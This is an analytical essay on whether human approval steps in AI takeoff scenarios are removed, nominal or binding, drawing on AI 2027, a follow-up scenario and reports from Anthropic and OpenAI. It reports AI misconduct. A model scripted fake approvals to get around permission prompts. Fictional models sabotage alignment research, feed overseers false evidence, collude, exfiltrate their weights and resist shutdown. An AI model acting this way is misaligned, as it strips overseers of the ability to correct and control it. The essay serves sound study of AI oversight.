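# Human approval steps in AI takeoff scenarios: removed, nominal or binding

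## What is a human approval step, and how can a scenario treat it?

A human approval step is a point at which work is not allowed to continue until a named person or body agrees. Takeoff scenarios describe how AI systems might take over AI research and speed it up sharply. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. During that period, people may still be able to refuse a training run, a share of the computing power or the use of a new model, or they may have lost that ability.

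In the simplest case, AI systems do most of a laboratory's research and have a successor ready, and a person must approve it before the laboratory puts it to work. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, faced a milder version of this in 2026, with people still directing the research. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing, describes a step the company had not used before. For 24 hours, Anthropic kept the first usable version of the model out of the internal tools in which Claude acts on its own, and gave only a small testing group access. Staff from alignment (the work of making a model pursue the goals its makers intend), interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. For example, they replayed a week of real coding requests offline and tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make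 up the trained network. They made a single recommendation to go ahead, and Anthropic lifted the block after research leadership reviewed it.

With earlier models, staff could start using a version as soon as the evaluations run during training looked good enough. The new window was stricter, but Anthropic discovered the most concerning behaviours only afterwards, in monitored internal use.

### How fast the work around an approval might move

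Most takeoff scenarios depend on a feedback loop in which better AI systems do more and better AI research, which yields better systems. If AI-made improvements in software (training methods, data and code) make progress accelerate without more hardware, the result is a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes this loop from two others, one through chip design and one through chip factories. The software loop can run fastest because training a leading model takes about three months, while building a chip factory takes years.

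Whether the software loop accelerates depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, more efficient software means a larger research workforce on the same chips. If r is above 1, that workforce grows faster than the problems get harder, so each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. Progress slows if r is below 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, with substantial uncertainty. Forethought gives the software loop only about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself.

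The progress multiplier is how many times faster algorithmic progress runs with AI help than without it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) uses it throughout a month-by-month story of a fictional company named OpenBrain. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes a week and a half of ordinary algorithmic progress in one week. At 10, it makes about ten months' worth in a month. The multiplier covers better algorithms but not additional computing power, and diminishing returns still apply but arrive earlier. It also includes the time that experiments take, so by the same logic it should include any time the research spends waiting for approval. At a multiplier of 10, a laboratory would lose about ten days of ordinary progress during a 24-hour wait if all its work had to stop, though Anthropic's window held back only one model.

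### Which decisions can need approval

The decisions differ a great deal in size. Roughly from small to large, with the people who usually take them:

- Merging code, which means accepting a change into the shared codebase. A researcher or engineer reviews a colleague's work and says yes or no. The colleague is now often an AI: Chan and colleagues report that the AI-written share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.
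- Allocating compute, the chips and hours that experiments and training use. Research leads divide small amounts and executives large ones. A government can do it too, as China's leadership does in *AI 2027* when it directs over 80% of new chips to a single site.
- Starting a training run. Executives decide on the large ones. In August 2026, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* records, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.
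- Internal deployment, the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Research leadership reviewed this decision for Mythos Preview. For its Astra model, OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation before broader internal use.
- Public release. Executives decide, and a board may be able to delay or reverse them.
- Changing the AI's rules. *AI 2027* uses the name Spec for the written goals and rules that an AI learns to follow in training. Company leaders would normally approve a change to such a document, but their approval covers only the text. OpenBrain can train a model on the Spec and has no way to check that the model has internalised it.

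Internal deployment probably matters more in a takeoff than its place in this list suggests. A new model can start work on its successor as soon as staff switch it on, even if the public doesn't know it exists.

Governments play little part in most of these decisions. In *AI 2027*, the executive branch is by February 2027 more or less the only actor that could stop OpenBrain. The President is given options up to full nationalisation but for now only adds security requirements to a defence contract. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring independent evaluation of AI systems before internal deployment, which companies now mostly decide on alone.

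### Removed, nominal and binding approvals

A scenario can treat any of these steps as removed, nominal or binding. A removed approval is one that no longer exists, or that a definition or model leaves out. An approval can disappear without anyone abolishing it. For example, OpenBrain trains its Agent-2 model almost continuously and updates the weights every day. The model is never finished, so a rule that someone must approve each finished model would never apply.

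A nominal approval still exists, but its outcome no longer depends on the merits of the request. This is the rubber stamp. The approver may be unable to follow the work, or may see no way of saying no. Anthropic reports a small and very literal instance. An earlier version of Mythos Preview, after a block had stopped it from skipping permission prompts altogether, started a second agent with the default permissions. It then wrote a script that simulated the keypress for "approve" whenever that agent met a prompt. The prompts still appeared, and no person answered them. (Anthropic found agents started with looser permissions than the user likely intended in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.)

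An approval step is binding if people can refuse, and their refusal is respected and changes what happens. A binding approval can still be a mistake. For example, Anthropic's research leadership may have been fully able to keep Mythos Preview out of its tools, but it would still have approved its use there based on evidence that did not include the worst behaviours.

### Four tests of a binding approval

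Whether an approval step is binding depends on what happens to bad requests. Outsiders seldom see such requests, but they can examine the arrangements around the step.

Work should stop while the request is pending. Anthropic's window meets this test for the use it covered, and OpenAI's rule for alerts during training comes close. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, teams should then pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Stopping when in doubt is the right default, but the agents may carry on for up to an hour first, and a fast AI workforce can do more in that time than the people watching it.

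The approver also needs evidence that does not come only from the applicant. Evidence is often presented in a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Safety cases are already used in aviation and nuclear power. But if the developer writes the safety case and the approver reads nothing else, the approver has only the applicant's side. Since April 2026, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023, revised repeatedly since) has allowed the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, to request external review of the company's risk reports. The Trust also approves the choice of reviewers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a weaker provision, that the company "may" seek input from external experts.

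Outside reviewers do not fully solve the problem when the request concerns an AI, because much of their evidence comes from how the AI behaves in tests. Anthropic found signs in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests that Mythos Preview was privately considering whether it was being tested. The company thinks that rate is low enough that, with its other evidence, it still has a reasonably comprehensive picture. A higher rate would weaken every approval that relied on such tests.

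An approver must also be able to bear the consequences of refusing. If they expect a refusal to hand the lead to a rival or end a career, their power to refuse is mostly nominal. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It accepted these consequences, so it could bear a refusal of that size at the time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart of the large run to 28 August, after the company had put new safety and security requirements in place. This doesn't establish what OpenAI would do with a rival three months behind and a multiplier of 10, when a delay of the same few weeks would mean losing far more progress.

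Finally, people and machines must obey the refusal. The script that pressed "approve" fails this condition. OpenAI has tested Astra for similar behaviour in trials that each began just after an automated reviewer had refused an action. The model could stop, look for a safer route, retry much the same command or exploit a poor configuration to get round the reviewer. OpenAI reports that Astra never tried to circumvent the review. That is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and a refusal from software is not quite the same as one from a person.

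### Two hard cases

An approval step that has never led to a refusal could be either nominal or binding. OpenAI's board has a four-member Safety and Security Committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. The committee and the full board both have authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that it never had. The committee might be a rubber stamp, or executives might fix problems before seeking approval because they expect to be refused otherwise. In the second case, the lack of refusals would be a result of the committee's influence.

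Counting refusals is also a poor guide because it misses requests that delay a release. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group, a body of internal safety leaders, can recommend approval, ask for further evaluation or ask for stronger protections. If a release waits until someone has completed the evaluation or added the protections, the request has worked as a refusal.

The board committee does reasonably well on the first test, since it can hold up a release. It looks weaker on the second, because company leadership briefs it on the safety evaluations. Nobody can judge the third and fourth until the committee refuses something the company badly wants, so it is fairer to call the committee "not shown to be binding" than "nominal".

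The committee that refuses and is ignored fails the fourth test. If the model goes into use whatever the committee finds, the committee's approval is nominal, however careful its reasons. But being ignored differs from being overruled by someone with the right to do so. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. Executives already made the decisions in 2023, and the board could reverse them, according to The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). If leadership weighs the group's objection and rejects it, the group was an adviser and the approval step was leadership's decision. The four tests then apply to leadership, and after that to the board. Naming a committee in a scenario therefore tells readers little unless the writer also says whose refusal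 is final.

### Who decides in a story, and who decides in a model

In a narrative scenario, someone eventually has to release the model or hold it back. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain chooses to keep Agent-2 in-house, and a joint Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials later supervises OpenBrain. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play leaders, companies or AIs and take turns making decisions. Its writers wanted to make concrete claims that others could dispute. The drawback is that readers see one person approve and don't learn how likely a refusal was. *AI 2027* partly addresses this with two endings from roughly the same premises, one where the race continues and one where it slows.

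A quantitative model can leave out human decision-makers entirely. Its variables are things like research effort, computing power and software efficiency, and none of them has to represent a person who might refuse. Forethought says its estimates hold "absent human bottlenecks like regulation", and that the overall likelihood of acceleration is lower after accounting for such bottlenecks.

Chan and colleagues' analysis of the feedback loop lists at least four frictions: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as training runs. It does not list human refusal. Yet in the same paper, their policy proposals describe an intelligence explosion as an "unprecedentedly rapid series of decisions to train and deploy" more capable systems. These descriptions are compatible because the analysis covers what the loop could do if people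 approved every request immediately, while the proposals address the people who would have to approve them.

A modeller who leaves approval steps out of a calculation has removed them, even if the modeller fully expects boards and governments to say no. The result is a conditional forecast of what would happen without those steps. It is useful as long as readers consider that condition before relying on its calendar dates.

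## What do the human approvals in AI 2027 decide?

One human decision in *AI 2027* matters far more than the rest, judged by what would have happened if the answer had been no. In October 2027, the joint Oversight Committee votes on whether OpenBrain may keep using a model named Agent-4. Most of the earlier approvals don't cover the work that matters, and many of the later ones rest on evidence that AIs have prepared. Counting approvals is a poor way to find out who is in control, because in the worse of the two endings people are still giving permission in 2030, a few months before an AI kills nearly all of them.

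### Before October 2027

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has agreed to share its models before deployment with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. By May 2027 the company has been running Agent-3, which writes code better than any human engineer, for about two months without releasing it or sharing it with the institute. This doesn't break the agreement, because OpenBrain defines deployment as external deployment only. The definition removes the step without anyone having to overrule the institute. Even under a wider definition, the institute would have gained evidence and some warning but no power to block the model, because OpenBrain had promised to share its models, not to wait for approval.

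Few other people are in a position to object. In a note to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of its writers, put 250 people in the "silo" that knows the full abilities of the previous model, Agent-2. OpenBrain employs 200 of them, ten of whom work on alignment. The other 50 are officials, including five from the US AI Safety Institute. Congress and the courts are too divided or deferential to the President, too slow and too poorly informed to intervene. In May a new requirement for security clearances reduces the number of insiders further. Some people sympathetic to AI safety lose their jobs or influence because others fear they might leak.

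At OpenBrain, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to stop, whereas an approval step normally puts it on whoever wants to go ahead. In April, the company plans to align Agent-3, verify that it is aligned, and then use it to align the next model. The verification is inconclusive, because Agent-3's behaviour is consistent both with having absorbed its rules and with waiting for a chance to break them. OpenBrain moves on to the next model anyway, since nobody has specific evidence of trouble and most people in the silo think the training worked.

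In June, 250,000 copies of Agent-3 write, test and push code on their own, using 6% of OpenBrain's computing power. Experiments use another 25%. Nobody approves individual changes any more, which engineers used to do by reviewing each other's code. Human researchers give high-level feedback and help with the few tasks where they still add much. Removing them completely would slow research by 50%.

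The 50% figure can make the researchers sound more powerful than they are. The progress multiplier is 10 at this point, so half speed would presumably mean a multiplier of about 5, which is still more than the 4 that Agent-3 gave the company in March. The figure is an estimate of what the researchers' judgement and planning add to the work, and it doesn't cover what they could prevent. They could perhaps prevent a good deal, since Agent-3 is not yet scheming against the company and would probably stop if they told it to, but nobody tries.

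Because computing power has become the bottleneck, OpenBrain also decides to train almost continuously instead of starting new giant training runs. As with Agent-2, this leaves no separate run for anyone to approve. Meanwhile, Agent-3 starts to suggest how to divide resources. Staff are reluctant to defer to it at first, but become less so as its short-term advice turns out well.

In July, OpenBrain gives outside evaluators Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of Agent-3, a week before its public release. Their preliminary results suggest that it is extremely dangerous. One evaluator trains it further on public data about biological weapons, and its instructions for amateurs look scarily effective. OpenBrain releases it anyway. One argument for the release is that the model is very hard to jailbreak, so terrorists can do little with it while it stays on OpenBrain's servers. But OpenBrain is launching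 in response to its rivals, and nothing in the story suggests that any test result could have delayed the launch, so the evaluators are only advisers.

The White House comes closer to a real power of refusal in August, when officials and OpenBrain agree on a system for emergency shutdown of datacentres where anyone detects something suspicious. Neither ending mentions anyone using it. The government also draws up a plan to take datacentres from trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, and this plan is used in one of the endings.

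By September, Agent-4 is running and is better at AI research than any human. *AI 2027* compares OpenBrain's staff, in their relation to the AIs, to the company's board of directors. A board can formally stop almost anything a company does, but it learns about most of it from the managers it would have to stop. Agent-4 has a similar role to those managers, since it already runs much of the company's daily business, including its cybersecurity.

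Monitoring then turns up signs that Agent-4 is secretly sabotaging alignment research. The safety team asks the leaders to shelve Agent-4, go back to Agent-3 and build something more transparent. The leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial, DeepCent (China's leading AI company) is only two months behind, and the meetings end without a pause. This approval was probably binding, in that the leaders could have stopped Agent-4 and seem to have considered it seriously, but they were not willing to accept the delay.

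### The October vote

The question reaches the government through a whistleblower, who gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, rather than through any procedure. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the White House, already nervous about the pace of progress, amends its existing procurement contract with OpenBrain to create the Oversight Committee. Several government employees sit on the committee alongside the company's leadership, so some of its members are the people it supervises. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive but backs off when employees protest.

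The worried researchers ask the committee to end all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that the whole project depends on a model that may be misaligned, and that years of progress are happening in weeks. Less worried colleagues reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up America's lead, unless the government can sabotage the Chinese project or reach a last-minute treaty.

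The chief executive, who only pretends to be neutral, proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and better monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. Such conditions amount to a refusal only if the model can't be used until they are met, and Agent-4 would stay in use throughout. The committee could therefore accept the compromise and feel that it had imposed conditions while changing very little.

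Agent-4 is already at work when the committee meets, so the members are deciding whether to stop using it, not whether to start. Its use continues while they deliberate, so never voting would have the same effect as approving it. OpenBrain's algorithmic progress multiplier was about 50 in September, so a week of deliberation brings roughly another year's worth of ordinary progress.

Even so, the vote is binding. The committee can vote either way, OpenBrain obeys the result, and the rest of the story depends on it.

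### How approval becomes nominal in the race ending

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 internally. OpenBrain announces extra safety measures, which in practice are a change to the Spec, some retraining and other quick fixes. The warning signs then disappear, and the leaders are easily convinced that the risk has gone too. The fixes haven't worked, but the researchers who lost the argument have nobody left to appeal to.

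The approval at this stage is mistaken, but it only becomes nominal a few weeks later. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. When people ask about the research, Agent-4 says it is too complicated for them, which is only partly true. The alignment team writes more urgent memos, and the company ignores them as it did the earlier ones. In November, OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally "after some debate on alignment and control issues", so people still discuss and approve the deployment.

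From then on Agent-5 controls what the committee sees. Having read the company's messages and email, it knows what evidence would make the members halt development, and it makes sure that none appears. It also supplies evidence that makes them trust it more. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the example of a fake interpretability tool that is accurate in every test case and then falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. The monitoring is weak because the outdated Agent-2 does most of it. Agent-3 and Agent-4 cost more to run than Agent-5, and it is hard to justify spending more on a less capable model. Humans can still read all the code, but they can't understand it.

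AI 2027 argues in an appendix that its story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, without almost magical powers of persuasion. The committee had already decided that things were probably fine, nothing bad had visibly happened since, and China was close behind. In that situation, an ordinary lobbyist who also wrote the committee's briefing papers could have a lot of influence over its decisions.

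In the race ending, humans still exercise real authority when they refuse a treaty to pause. The Chinese leadership, frightened by its own experts' case for misalignment, offers unprecedented concessions in return for the treaty, and most of the American public supports talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning, and he agrees with them, giving up one of the last good chances to slow down.

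By December, senior officials talk to Agent-5 for hours a day, and losing it would feel to them like losing a laptop and a best friend at once. Humans could probably still shut it down, but its bad requests look exactly like its good ones. An approval can therefore be nominal even when humans are physically able to refuse.

By mid-2028 Agent-5 has almost complete control of OpenBrain's computing power. It still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept what it recommends. These approvals are nominal because Agent-5 has prepared the evidence for them and the system meant to catch it lying no longer works. The high acceptance rate alone is weak evidence of this, since people would also nearly always follow an excellent and honest adviser.

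One approval from the same period shows that an accurate safety case may help little. Before the public release, a safety case demonstrates that Agent-5 would always refuse malicious requests from bad actors. Kokotajlo and Lifland remark in a note that this one is actually true, so an official who checked it would find no error. But the danger comes from Agent-5's own goals, which the safety case doesn't cover.

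After this, people also remove approvals outright. Military commanders put aside their discomfort and take humans out of the loop, and both America and China set up special economic zones without the usual red tape. In early 2030 Consensus-1, the AI that has replaced Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, has little trouble getting permission to expand onto land where people live. It attacks about three months later. In the epilogue, bioengineered human-like creatures sit in office-like settings, look at readouts and excitedly approve of everything, because that satisfies some of Agent-4's drives.

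### What the refusal achieves in the slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess because of immense public pressure and its members' own fears of misalignment. The researchers do not get everything they asked for, since the faction that wants to go fast is still strong and OpenBrain leaves Agent-4 running for now.

OpenBrain locks the shared memory bank through which half a million copies of Agent-4 had been communicating. The copies now have to write to one another in English on the company's chat system, where weaker models can read every message. The alignment team collects the lies it finds there and uses them to train a lie detector. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies its expertise by five. The researchers isolate frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each one the same questions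 about its earlier research. The copies' answers contradict one another.

OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to interpret the inner workings of AI models and was hiding the results so that it could align the next system to itself. The company finally shuts Agent-4 down and restarts older models. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that the evidence is enough for OpenBrain's leadership and would be "far more than enough evidence for most people".

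In September the leaders decline to act because the evidence is circumstantial. In October the committee partially restricts Agent-4 on the same evidence, and the restriction produces proof that Agent-4 is misaligned. If the committee had needed that proof before it could restrict Agent-4, the proof would probably never have turned up. A committee that can order a partial restriction under uncertainty is therefore more useful than one that can only shut a model down or leave it alone.

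The refusal slows OpenBrain's research. OpenBrain builds Safer-1, a model that thinks in readable English and speeds up algorithmic progress to 20 times the ordinary rate, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. That is still twice as fast as in June, when most of OpenBrain's staff could no longer contribute usefully. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can read its reasoning and would soon notice a plot. By December DeepCent has caught up.

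OpenBrain can accept the committee's refusal partly because the President gets it more chips. In November he uses the Defense Production Act, which gives him powers over industry, to effectively shut down the advanced AI projects of the five leading American competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times as much as DeepCent has. The companies' leaders could have made this very hard, but they accept token payments and choose not to sue, in return for a place in the new structure. The committee's binding refusal therefore depends on several chief executives not using their own power to refuse. The deal also leaves the country with one advanced AI project instead of six. If the merged company later makes a bad decision, no other American laboratory will be working at the frontier under different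 leaders.

### Who may change the rules

The merged leadership must then decide whose orders the AIs will follow. The old Spec is vague on this but seems to put OpenBrain's leaders at the top. A few people in the group fantasise about taking over the world, for instance by training the models to be secretly loyal to them. The committee now grows to include five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, among them the President, and the full committee must approve any change to the Spec.

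"Full" could mean that every member must agree, which would give each of the ten to twenty people a veto. It could also mean only that the committee must decide as a body, in which case a bare majority could rewrite the rules that the AIs obey. Several supporting measures suggest that the members distrust one another enough to want more than a majority vote. They can all inspect the logs of everyone's conversations with the models. The Spec prohibits the AIs from helping with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs, and it ranks the committee's formal orders above those of any single leader.

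This is the best-designed approval in the story, and it guards mainly against dangers from people. It would stop an executive who wanted a private army of AIs. It is weaker against a misaligned AI, because the committee can approve only the Spec's text. The rule against helping with unapproved changes also works only if the AIs follow the Spec. Relying on that is risky in November 2027, but tolerable because people can still read what Safer-1 is thinking.

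The committee does withstand political strain. Before the 2028 election, its members disagree about whether candidates may use the AI for campaign advice, and because the logs are open, nobody can get such advice in secret. They give both major parties the same access, partly on principle and partly because someone might otherwise blow the whistle. Nobody outside has a comparable check on the committee. According to the scenario's appendix on who rules the future, the committee could plausibly either hand its power back to democratic institutions eventually or keep it.

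### Is approval still binding in April 2028?

For a few months after the October vote, people at OpenBrain often reject models. To get from Safer-1 to Safer-2, the first aligned model in the series, the alignment team trains many misaligned models, reads their thoughts to find out what is wrong, discards them and tries again. Each rejection is a small decision based on evidence the team can follow.

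The next model, Safer-3, is no longer transparent to humans. Under the plan it is transparent to Safer-2, which people have reason to trust, and later models are likewise overseen by their predecessors. By April 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-4, a superintelligence, and almost a million AI researchers working around the clock at 40 times human speed. AIs have written most of the safety case and most of the tests. The safety case seems sound, and the tests suggest that OpenBrain's methods would catch a model that was working against it. The human researchers are divided, and some beg for more time. They don't get it, because DeepCent is too close, and OpenBrain tells its AIs to continue designing more capable systems.

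A defender of this approval could say that its evidence is good even though no human produced it. If Safer-2 is honest and reports honestly on Safer-3, and Safer-3 does the same for Safer-4, then a misaligned Safer-4 would have led to an unfavorable report and OpenBrain would have stopped. In the story, the reports are honest and Safer-4 is aligned. The plan also has people keep reading and debating the reports and safety cases because they don't fully trust the AIs.

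Even so, the April approval looks closer to nominal than to binding. The alignment team believes that if Safer-4 is misaligned, they won't be able to tell until it is too late. If they are right, they would have approved the model whether or not it was aligned. Work continues while they decide. Their requests for more time fail because of China, and nobody answers their worry about the evidence. AI 2027 also doesn't mention a committee vote, although the committee voted on the much weaker Agent-4 six months earlier.

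It is also hard to tell whether OpenBrain was really out of time. In February its multiplier was 200 and DeepCent's was 150, and it had five times the computing power. A week's pause would have allowed DeepCent about 150 weeks of ordinary algorithmic progress, or nearly three years. That sounds decisive, but the story never gives the size of OpenBrain's lead in the same units, so readers can't check whether a week was affordable. (Kokotajlo and Lifland call the multipliers, which come from the scenario's takeoff supplement, highly uncertain.)

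The leaders were partly responsible for the shortage. In February, Safer-3 offered them several strategies, including a deal with China that would let them proceed more slowly. According to one of the notes, Safer-3 thought it could reduce the remaining risk of losing control of its successors if it had more leeway to be careful. After consulting his advisers and the committee, the President chose to try to win outright. That human decision had real consequences, and it was probably the last one that could have made refusal a realistic option in April.

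The AIs still negotiate a deal in July. DeepCent-2, the misaligned Chinese model, secretly offers to divide the resources of space with Safer-4, and the two draft a decoy treaty for the public. Safer-4 reports the whole discussion accurately to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only the decoy story. Both governments then approve the treaty, but only the Americans know what they are agreeing to, assuming Safer-4 is honest.

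### How much hangs on one or two votes

The committee votes 6–4 in both endings, for slowing down in one and for continuing in the other, so the decision would be reversed if two members of the majority changed sides. If only one did, the vote would be tied. AI 2027 gives no rule for a tie, but since Agent-4 is already in use, a tie would most likely leave it in use. If so, slowing down requires six votes and continuing requires only five.

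AI 2027 doesn't identify the ten members or say which of them vote differently. In both versions, they have heard the same researchers and read the same memo. The public anger and private fear that explain the slowdown vote are also present in the race version. The endings therefore differ without any new fact, which is plausible because people on a divided committee can weigh the same evidence differently on different days.

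The writers considered the race ending the most plausible continuation, so the matching scores should not be read as even odds. They finished that ending first, then looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the second ending was harder to write because they were steering towards a good outcome from a difficult situation. They also think it very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4. The vote takes place only if Agent-4 is caught, someone then leaks the memo, and the government responds by taking seats on a committee.

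A narrow vote need not be final. In an ordinary institution, four dissenters out of ten would bring the matter back as soon as they had something new. The race ending doesn't rule out a second vote in November or December, but the members never see a reason to hold one, because by then Agent-5 decides what they see. The October vote matters so much mainly because it is the last one held on evidence that an AI had not arranged.

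### Would Agent-4 have let the committee act?

One objection to the slowdown ending is that Agent-4 is far too passive. It runs the company's cybersecurity, is more capable than its overseers in the relevant fields, and has good reason to fear the vote. It could have planted a hidden way back into the network before anyone restricted it. It could also have let a competitor steal its weights and blamed the theft on how hard they were to protect, or helped the faction that wanted to go fast while discrediting the other.

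Kokotajlo has called this a good objection, which he had considered but decided not to change the story for. He offers several reasons why Agent-4 might not act. It may excel at AI research but be less good at company politics. The committee might decide out of its sight and lock the memory bank before it could react. Acting earlier, while people were still gathering evidence, would have been very risky for it. And if Agent-4 could have talked its way out, the story would end more or less as it does in the race ending, so the objection may only make the slowdown ending less likely.

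The objection largely holds despite this. Doing nothing is also risky for Agent-4 if a shutdown is a serious possibility, and locking the memory of half a million copies would take planning and testing on a network that Agent-4 guards. Kokotajlo has granted that such strategies are plausible, though he doubts that they are all low-risk, and none of them came up when his group played through the scenario as an exercise.

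The scenario's notes give the objection some support. In the race ending, Kokotajlo and Lifland think Agent-4 could more likely than not break into the servers it runs on, and that it might then control what the human teams see on their screens. In the slowdown ending, the same model is caught through its chat messages at nearly the same date. Locking the memory makes coordination harder, which may explain some of the difference. But the committee could lock it only if Agent-4 hadn't already prepared for that, so in October 2027 the committee is relying on Agent-4 to obey while investigating it for disobedience.

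### What the writers endorse

AI 2027 doesn't offer either ending as a proposal, though its writers say that choosing to slow down is better than choosing to race. They don't endorse many of the other decisions in either branch, and they think the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions about alignment. They describe that ending as their best guess at how people might muddle through with luck, rude awakenings and virtuous people winning power struggles. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group behind AI 2027 now proposes to delay superintelligence until 2040 and to spread power across more companies and countries, whereas the slowdown ending concentrates it in one project.

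The table lists the main approvals in the order they occur in the story. It classes a decision as binding if a refusal would have taken effect, even if the decision was mistaken.

| Date | Who decides | What they could refuse | What they refuse | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the branch** | | | | |
| May 2027 | Nobody outside OpenBrain and the US government; the UK institute gets no model | Internal use of Agent-3 | Nothing | Removed, by the definition of "deployment" |
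| June 2027 | Nobody, for individual changes | Code written by Agent-3 | Nothing | Removed |
| June 2027 | OpenBrain, with advice from Agent-3 | New giant training runs | New giant runs, in favour of continuous training | Binding, but future runs no longer need a decision to start |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain, after a week of outside tests | Release of Agent-3-mini | Nothing | Nominal, as far as the outside tests are concerned |
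| September 2027 | OpenBrain's leadership | Further use of Agent-4 | Nothing | Binding |
| **Race ending** | | | | |
| October 2027 | Oversight Committee, 6–4 | Further use of Agent-4 | Nothing | Binding |
| November 2027 | OpenBrain | Internal use of Agent-5 | Nothing | Nominal |
| November 2027 | The President | A treaty to pause | The treaty | Binding |
| Mid-2028 | Company and government authorities | Agent-5's high-level decisions | Almost nothing | Nominal |
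| Early 2030 | Human authorities | Expansion into inhabited areas | Nothing of consequence | Nominal |
| **Slowdown ending** | | | | |
| October 2027 | Oversight Committee, 6–4, then OpenBrain | Further use of Agent-4 | Its shared memory, then all use of it | Binding |
| November 2027 | The President and rival chief executives | Moving rivals' computing power to OpenBrain | Nothing; the executives cooperate | Binding |
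| From November 2027 | The full Oversight Committee | Changes to the Spec | No case shown | Binding by design, but untested |
| By January 2028 | OpenBrain's alignment team | Candidate models on the way to Safer-2 | Many misaligned models | Binding |
| April 2028 | OpenBrain | Further work by Safer-4 on more capable systems | Nothing; requests for more time fail | Close to nominal |
| July 2028 | The American and Chinese governments | The treaty drafted by the AIs | Nothing | Binding in Washington if Safer-4 is honest; nominal in Beijing |

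## How do other scenarios treat the people in charge?

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) keeps the dates of *AI 2027* and changes two main assumptions. Agent-4 now resists, and OpenBrain has two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each a month behind it. In a comment published with the scenario, Kokotajlo accepts that Agent-4's passivity in the original slowdown ending was a flaw.

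### A refusal that arrives late

Elaris makes the first important refusal in early 2027. The other two companies let their models think in "neuralese", internal vectors that people can't read, because it makes the models much more capable. Elaris tries it, finds that it makes misbehaviour harder to catch, and stays with readable text. The company loses ground for months and adopts neuralese only after NeuroMorph's interpretability research lets it train such a model without the earlier problems. The resulting model, Elara-3, turns out to be mostly aligned.

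Evidence against Agent-4 accumulates at OpenBrain in September. Agent-4 has predicted this and doesn't wait for a decision. It uses its large role in the company's cybersecurity to let the next Chinese attempt to steal its weights succeed, then hides the evidence of the theft. By the time a whistleblower's leak of the safety memo forces the US government to act, a copy of Agent-4 is working at DeepCent alongside that company's own misaligned model, Deep-1.

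The President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other's alignment. The Department of Energy presides, but the AIs do the substantive work, including tests that no human team could have designed alone. Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its logs, and it points to whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3. The human scientists find the results ambiguous and conclude that a misaligned model could probably protect its goals from further training. If so, the compromise OpenBrain's chief executive offers in *AI 2027*, more safety training while Agent-4 keeps working, would achieve nothing.

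The White House decides that it can't run an AI that is "more likely than not to be misaligned", and the President orders OpenBrain to terminate every copy. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders require much stronger evidence, and they keep Agent-4 because the evidence against it is circumstantial. The President's order causes the United States to fall behind China. OpenBrain still obeys, so the approval is binding for every copy the President can reach.

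He can't reach the stolen copy of Agent-4 at DeepCent. DeepCent's researchers rely on Deep-1 to interpret the American test results, and Deep-1, by now Agent-4's ally, encourages them to doubt the findings. DeepCent freezes Agent-4 anyway, partly because it fears sabotage and partly because its own model is nearly as good. Before the freeze is complete, Agent-4 copies its weights to crypto-mining farms and small cloud providers around the world. In November it publishes the weights and offers its services to several dozen governments, promising that they can switch it off whenever they like.

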